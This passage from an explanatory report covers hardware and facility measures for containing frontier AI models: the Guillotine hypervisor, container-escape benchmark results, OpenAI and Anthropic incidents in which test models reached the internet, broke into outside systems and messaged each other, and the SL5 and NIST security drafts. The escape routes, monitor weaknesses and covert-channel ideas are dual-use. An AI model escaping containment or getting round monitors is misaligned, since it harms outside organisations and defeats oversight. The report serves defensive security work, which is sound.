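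The administrators' console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals. If either stops receiving them, the machine goes offline, so the model gains nothing by cutting the connection between them. Disconnecting the cables works even if the model has taken over all the software, but it doesn't help if the model has already sent data or a copy of itself elsewhere.

Guillotine can't protect against a model that a developer runs on an ordinary server. Mickens and colleagues therefore want the law to require a Guillotine-style hypervisor for models that pose a systemic risk, a category the EU's AI Act already uses. Regulators could check remotely, through attestation, that a running model uses one, and could inspect the hardware seals and cable-cutting machinery in person. The researchers accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, and suggest that governments reduce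 the legal liability of companies that comply but whose models still cause harm.

### Speed, detection and useful outputs

Nobody has built a processor like this, and Mickens and colleagues present neither a prototype nor measurements. They concede that their discussion is speculative, because the models they fear didn't exist when they wrote. They argue that society acted too late on climate change and social media, even though some people recognised the dangers early. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the design would work.

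Checking every GPU command could be slow. The imitated decode step in an earlier section used 181 commands and took about 2.6 milliseconds on an unprotected GPU. If the hypervisor took 12 microseconds to check each command, about the minimum delay that NVIDIA's confidential mode adds, the step would take 2.2 milliseconds longer. Combining the commands into one CUDA graph would reduce the number of checks, but the hypervisor would have to check the whole graph at once.

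GIFT gives some reason for optimism, because its monitor also checks every GPU program and slows serving only slightly. But GIFT only compares labels, whereas Guillotine requires the hypervisor to watch each exchange as it happens and pass its observations to a detector. GPUs running a large model also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the CPU cores.

The detector, which decides when a model is misbehaving, is the least developed part of the proposal. The whole system relies on it, but Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box. They explain that defining rogue behaviour involves several disciplines and that the best detection method depends on the model. Some of the detectors they sketch read the model's internal state and alter or stop a dangerous answer as it forms, while others filter suspicious prompts and harmful answers. Guillotine would give any of these detectors the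 access it needs and keep the model from tampering with it.

It wouldn't make them accurate. Mickens and colleagues argue that methods for interpreting a model's reasoning are fragile, which is also a reason to doubt a detector that relies on those methods. If the detector misses an attack, the model stays at the standard level unless an administrator notices.

Even a perfect boundary has to let some output through, or the model is useless. The hospital's doctors will act on the model's advice, and its programmers may run code the model wrote. The hypervisor can inspect all of this output, but it can't easily distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones. The voting rule limits the damage if a model manipulates some of the administrators, but nothing similar protects the doctors.

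### Known container weaknesses in a controlled test

Many agents run in ordinary containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios that test whether models can escape from containers. In each scenario, the researchers put a model in a container with a known weakness and told it to escape. The model succeeded if it read a particular file outside the container. The whole test ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still confined.

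Four of the weaknesses were in Kubernetes settings, eight in the container software or its configuration, and six in the Linux kernel. In the first round, each model made five attempts at each scenario. The strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, escaped in about half of their attempts. They did best on simple configuration mistakes, succeeded 40% of the time at medium difficulty, and never escaped at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

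A few months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. This round allowed 40 times as many tokens per attempt, so the improvement is not due to the model alone. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, which is a success rate of 84% if it made all 90 planned attempts. In every failure, the test environment had stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to damage the model caused while trying to escape.

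The researchers put the weaknesses there on purpose, told the models to escape and didn't monitor them, so these results don't show that models can escape from a well-maintained container. The tests also excluded attacks on the hypervisor and hardware side channels. But real containers often have weaknesses like the easier ones in the tests. During development, models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't intended, two of them through default login settings that the researchers hadn't changed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with containers inside it as an additional barrier.

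### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had meant to keep the models offline.

OpenAI ran its tests in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but the models could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, which could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online. They obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They also used the package service to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately. The incident didn't affect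 OpenAI's customer data.

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, but the models were back online by 8 July. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

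Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines connected. The models therefore didn't have to break through any barrier to get online.

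In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. One of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real, while an older one continued. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the tests gave the models instructions to attack and misleading information about where they were.

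OpenAI had replaced live internet access in frontier training with a stored copy of the web, but it had another failure on 20 September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that a model got out through a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October.

### Would better hardware have prevented this?

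Separate processor cores and memory wouldn't have prevented these failures, because the models got online through network connections that the companies had permitted or left open by mistake. In OpenAI's July case, the models couldn't reach the internet directly but could use a service that could. An operator therefore has to judge each permitted connection by everything the computer at the other end can reach.

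Guillotine's rule that every request passes through the hypervisor would have helped more, but not reliably. A hypervisor that granted no network port would have blocked all three routes, but the tests needed some connections, and OpenAI's models sent their requests to an approved service. Blocking those requests would again have depended on the detector recognising them as abnormal. Other precautions would not have required a new processor. OpenAI could have put the package service on a network with no route to the internet and copied approved packages to it in advance, and Anthropic could have checked before testing that the machines were offline.

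Hardware matters more once an operator has closed the easier routes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reported that agents the company had told to attack its defences could communicate between virtual machines that were supposed to be separate. Guillotine's separate cores would not necessarily stop this, because they separate a model from its hypervisor, not from other models. Giving each workload its own physical machine would remove most shared hardware but cost much more.

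OpenAI now concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring and restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines, on clusters cut off from the internet. OpenAI says the stricter controls have brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

Some outside connections remain. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing depends on them. In Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that physically disconnecting AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubts that the added security would justify the expense.

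## Securing the whole data centre: the SL5 standard and NIST's draft

A developer that wants to keep its most capable model off the internet has to order suitable chips, construct a suitable building, vet its staff and plan how results will leave the facility. Two US drafts from 2026 address parts of this problem. One, from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, describes a facility meant to withstand the world's most capable spies. The other, from NIST, covers the computing equipment of AI data centres in general.

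### Security levels defined by the attacker

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5. The levels come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues ranked defences by the attackers they could stop. They described 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. According to the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can fend off amateurs, one at level 3 can fend off criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 has to hold out against a state that has made it a priority target.

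*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes that last attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. It has years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. No tester could stage such an attack, so an inspector can check whether a developer has the required defences but not whether they would stop the attacker. The standard says only that SL5 could "plausibly" do so.

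The standard protects model weights, research that would help a rival build a similar model, and the model's inputs and outputs. It is meant mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The protected network has no connection to the outside, so the hospital could not send a question to a model kept there.

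### Forty-three controls that take years to arrange

The SL5 standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires an organisation to isolate parts of its system that support certain tasks, with blanks for the parts and the tasks. SL5 fills in the parts as the machines that hold the weights, and the tasks as training, inference and other work that needs direct access to them. An organisation that already follows SP 800-53 can therefore see what SL5 would change.

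Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers 43 controls in ten families. Ten of the controls mostly refer to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains. The draft deliberately covers only measures that a developer has to start years ahead. A company can install another firewall in weeks, but it can't easily shield a finished building or add a circuit to a finished chip. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

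Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat. They expect most defences against spies to work against it too, and leave measures specific to such models to a later version.

### A network inside a network

Guillotine would cut a machine's cables if its model misbehaved, whereas the SL5 network has no outside connection to begin with. The network can still span several sites, including remote offices, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

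The weights sit in smaller areas within this network, called Weight Enclaves. Training, inference and research into a model's internal workings take place there. The machines run only software that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively. If a model designs an experiment, the experiment runs outside the enclave on a confined machine with few privileges, so any mistake or trick in the model's code has no direct access to the weights.

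An air gap doesn't stop harmful data that staff bring in. A training document might contain examples meant to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, or instructions to hijack an agent. The standard requires all outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area while software screens it. People review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no known detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and that the defence depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

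### A limit on how fast data can leave

The standard's main defence against theft is a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the cap, so it still holds if an attacker has taken over the software undetected.

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 TB. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need 93 days at 1 megabit per second. At about four bytes per token, the slower connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text every second, which might be enough for a research group. The standard sets no bandwidth figure and leaves each developer to choose one for its own model.

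Thiergart and colleagues state that this works only because weights are much larger than the answers people need from the model. A thief could compress the weights, and rounding each number to four bits would cut the 93 days to about 46. A developer can save capacity for legitimate work by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave.

Small secrets get past the cap easily. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than a millisecond to send at 1 megabit per second. The standard allows developers to carry encrypted weights between sites on disks, so anyone who obtained such a disk and its key would have the model. Research ideas are also small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away, and lists 44 ways to attack them. For these secrets, a developer has to rely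 on other defences, such as vetting, monitoring and well-protected keys.

### Training across several sites

The bandwidth cap meant to slow the theft of weights also slows training across multiple sites. The standard requires each Weight Enclave to be in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. If two sites trained copies of the trillion-parameter model and exchanged 1 TB of updates over the 1-megabit connection, one exchange would take 93 days. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks.

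Many developers want to do the opposite and train across several data centres, which Guo and Tomlinson explain gets around the limits on power and cooling at any one of them. Microsoft, they write, joins its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that the sites can train one model almost in real time. They also warn that attackers could intercept traffic on long links or impersonate one end to the other.

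Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day by disk during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They call this idea speculative. They also ask whether several encryption devices in series could make a long-distance link safe enough. If so, they might relax the rule; otherwise, a developer at SL5 may have to fit each training run into one facility.

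### Walls, racks and people

The standard's rules for the building borrow from ICD 705, which governs rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Every part of the SL5 network, including researchers' terminals, must be inside a "Red Zone" whose walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not create gaps in the shell, which matters in a building that needs so much power and cooling.

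Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. The standard therefore calls for shielding around Red Zones. It also calls for filtered power, because the electricity supply can carry signals too. Racks that process protected models need a second layer of shielding rated at 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues also mention that a model might use its hardware's emissions to send messages. The shielding would weaken this covert channel even if nobody had detected it.

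People enter one at a time through a small space between two interlocking doors. They can't bring in phones or other wireless devices. At least two people with the highest of five clearance levels must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. These rules would make it much harder to attach a recording device to a server's memory, as the TEE.fail researchers did, because an attacker would need an accomplice or have to deceive a second person. The standard also calls for inspecting critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards.

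### What the accelerator has to do by itself

In the standard's design, an accelerator (a GPU or another AI chip) receives encrypted data, decrypts it, computes, and encrypts the result before the host can access it. The accelerator must enforce this even if an attacker fully controls the host. Thiergart and colleagues say current products fall short in several ways, using NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs as their example.

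| Requirement | What it guards against | Position on Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in identity and attestation | A fake or altered accelerator | Available |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Taps on the connections | Built into the hardware |
| Memory the host can't open | A compromised host | Relies on the CPU's protection |
| Only signed programs run | Malicious programs | Relies on the CPU's protection |
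| Tamper protection for cores and memory | Someone who opens the chip | Outside NVIDIA's threat model |
| No harmful sequences of approved programs | Approved programs used in the wrong order | No mechanism |

The last row describes a composition attack. The developer might approve one GPU program that copies a block of memory and another that exports finished results, both harmless when used as intended. A compromised host could have the first program copy weights into the area reserved for results, then start the second. The weights would leave the accelerator even though both programs had valid signatures.

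Like confidential computing, this design would hide a misbehaving model from a monitor on the host. The monitor would have to run on the accelerator as approved software or work from the model's outputs alone.

### Ascend-CC: removing the CPU from what must be trusted

One way to close the gap is to stop relying on the CPU. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) did this on the Ascend 910A, an AI chip made by Huawei, where several of them work. They modified the chip's firmware and treated the whole host, including its CPU, as hostile.

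The owner of the model and the owner of the data each send their material encrypted. The chip then works in a fixed order:

1. It removes the settings that let the host read or write the memory it is about to use.
2. It decrypts the model and the data.
3. It checks that the programs and the list of tasks are the ones the model's owner approved.
4. It runs the model and encrypts the results.
5. Only then does it let the host reach the memory that holds the results.

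If the chip decrypted the data before shutting out the host, the host could copy it in the meantime. The third step deals with the composition attack, because if the host added a copying task, the list would change and the chip would not start.

Under this design, a tap on the server's main memory, like the one in TEE.fail, would capture only data that its owner had already encrypted.

With 2,000-token prompts, the design slowed a model with 125 million parameters by 0.91% and one with eight billion by 0.028%. These figures come from the design's developers, and the models they list have at most 13 billion parameters. Training a leading model takes thousands of linked chips, which have to exchange data safely with each other as well as with the host.

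Dhar and colleagues also leave out side-channel attacks, which an SL5 attacker would certainly try. Their design gives each chip to one customer at a time. They argue that sharing a chip is pointless for large models, since the models they tested filled over 90% of its 32 GB of memory. Giving each customer a whole chip suits an SL5 facility with one owner, but it would be expensive for a hospital that needs only a small model.

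Ascend-CC required no changes to the hardware, which suggests that some of the missing protections could arrive before a new generation of chips. But NVIDIA's GPUs accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so developers can't install a design like this on them unless NVIDIA adopts it.

### Permitting only programs that can't export data

The alternative is to restrict what the accelerator runs. A developer could combine many small operations into a few large GPU programs, known as fused kernels, which would leave the host far fewer pieces to rearrange. The developer would then check that these programs can't leak data, whether run alone or in any order.

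Fusing GPU programs into a few large ones reduces the number of sequences in which they can run. GIFT, the system that labels each user's data inside a serving engine, needed rules for 29 families of GPU programs. Twenty-nine separate programs can form 841 ordered pairs and 24,389 sequences of three, while three fused programs can form only nine pairs. But large programs are harder to write and check, and researchers who study a model's internals want to change them constantly.

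Thiergart and colleagues like this route because a developer wouldn't need a chipmaker's help, though the developer might find its own software harder to build. The route seems to solve only part of the problem, because the accelerator would still have to reject unapproved programs and prevent the host from accessing its memory, and on Blackwell both of these depend on the CPU. The standard lists the feasibility of both routes as an open question for training, inference and research on a model's internals.

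### How an AI data centre differs from a supercomputer

In NIST's draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson start from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. Like AI data centres, these join thousands of processors with fast networks. Guo and Tomlinson divide both kinds of facility into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and look for what AI has changed in each.

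An AI data centre's access zone differs greatly from a supercomputer's, which mostly serves people who log in to run their own jobs. The data centre may also take requests from customers' applications through its gateway, fetch outside documents while composing an answer, and share data with outside systems on behalf of agents. It therefore has more ways in, and its management zone has more activity to monitor.

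When the computing zone holds a very large cluster, some hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, and one failed machine can halt a training run that has lasted weeks. Developers therefore regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which training can resume. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, stresses that these copies are portable. More frequent failures require more checkpoints, and a thief can steal one from storage instead of attacking the GPUs.

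Some chips also make arithmetic errors without reporting a fault. Guo and Tomlinson call this silent data corruption and recommend software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. These errors complicate security work because a wrong result could come from a defective chip or from sabotage.

### Management controllers and the network between GPUs

Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in servers' management controllers, including leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces and ways to move from the controller to the server. Network cards, GPUs and storage controllers also have their own firmware, which ordinary security software on the server may be unable to inspect.

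A compromised controller endangers one server, but an attacker who controls the management network connecting the controllers may reach every controller in the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to treat this network as one of their most sensitive, isolate it, monitor it where possible and vet the companies that supply the firmware.

The Foundation for American Innovation finds that the networks carrying data between GPUs have no points at which an operator could inspect traffic or enforce rules, and that current monitoring tools may not cope with the volume. A conventional data centre inspects traffic as it enters and leaves, and often at firewalls between departments. During training, however, most traffic stays inside the cluster, and much of it moves directly from one machine's memory to another's without passing through either operating system. An intruder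 on this network might therefore go unnoticed for longer than on an office network.

SL5 partly avoids the need for inspection by encrypting the links and having accelerators identify each other before they exchange data. This stops outsiders from listening in, but it doesn't help if an intruder already controls an accelerator that the others trust.

### Cleaning a machine between tenants

Before the law firm takes over a server the hospital rented, the operator has to clear the disks and GPU memory and check that the hospital hasn't altered the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson warn about leftover data and altered firmware but don't set out a cleaning procedure. The closest they come is recommending a hardware root of trust, a component that checks each piece of firmware before the machine runs it. This can detect altered firmware, but it doesn't erase data.

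The NIST draft's other recommendations are general. It says operators should guard and monitor the gateway, log prompts and answers, check every user and device continuously, and require a person's approval before a model goes into service. Operators of high-security sites can also limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, much as SL5 does. The draft also recommends confidential computing, which it says "ensures" that data stays isolated from the operator, but TEE.fail and Fabricked are good reasons to doubt that claim.

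The draft covers only computing equipment. NIST is addressing buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff separately, so its guidance can't yet be compared with SL5 on construction or vetting.

The European standards body ETSI deals with shared accelerators more directly in *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), which is written for platform designers and has a clause on isolating accelerator resources. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, shared GPUs and other AI chips should keep each tenant's workload isolated from the others. The specification also provides for separate encryption keys for each tenant. Like SL5, it extends protection to the accelerator, describing a root of trust and a trusted start-up process for both the accelerator and the host. It is meant as a baseline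 for many kinds of platform, though, and a design that meets it could still be far from able to stop an attack by a state.

### Cost, lost speed and dependence on chipmakers

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what an SL5 facility would cost. Shielded buildings are expensive, but the greatest burden could be lost time. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that operators are reluctant to stop a cluster to investigate an incident because doing so wastes computing time. OpenAI's controls are much less strict than SL5, and the company says they have already slowed its research.

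In their daily work, researchers couldn't try out any code on a protected model until it had been tested and signed. Steven Adler objected to disconnected data centres because research teams would have to move to them. The standard addresses this by allowing remote offices, giving San Francisco as an example. But such an office must also be a Red Zone, so anyone without the highest clearance would need an escort even to sit at a terminal. That would be unworkable for a large research staff unless the developer cleared most of them.

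The Task Force replies that researchers can still work quickly outside the enclaves, where less trusted code may run. It also says developers should be able to activate SL5, but doesn't ask them to operate under it today. I expect this reply to persuade developers only partly, because they would have to pay for the buildings and chips years before they knew whether they needed them.

Developers can't get these chips with money alone, because only a few companies make leading accelerators, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that buyers have little influence over them. The standard tells developers to negotiate security features while a chip is being designed, and to test a sample on delivery. A chip for 2028 may already be past the design stage, which makes the fused-program route attractive despite its limits.

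Vetting is another weak point, because private companies can't investigate employees as thoroughly as governments can, and the attacker in the standard's definition has had decades to recruit people. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether developers will need government help, through classified contracts or new laws. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

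### What is binding, and who has adopted it

None of these three documents binds an AI developer by itself. The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit project. ETSI's specification is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. NIST's draft is voluntary for private companies, and its public comment period closed on 25 September 2026.

NIST's documents often become requirements later. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that US government contractors already have to follow SP 800-53, and that the final version of the new guidance could enter contracts in the same way. SL5 might benefit because it is built on SP 800-53, but no agency has to accept an overlay that outsiders wrote. The programme for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 overlay and its building rules, and on a separate RAND standard for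 level 3, which more developers could realistically meet.

Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 standard, but according to its acknowledgements, this doesn't imply endorsement. Neither the standard nor the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* names a developer that has adopted it. The Institute, which houses the Task Force, says current best practice falls short of SL5 and that developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. OpenAI's training clusters without internet access resemble one part of the design, but SL5 requires much more than an air gap.

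A claim to have reached SL5 would also be hard to check. RAND studied how regulators enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and concluded that compliance depends on capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The SL5 draft supplies requirements, but it lets the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that the building meets them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that gives any meaningful assurance.
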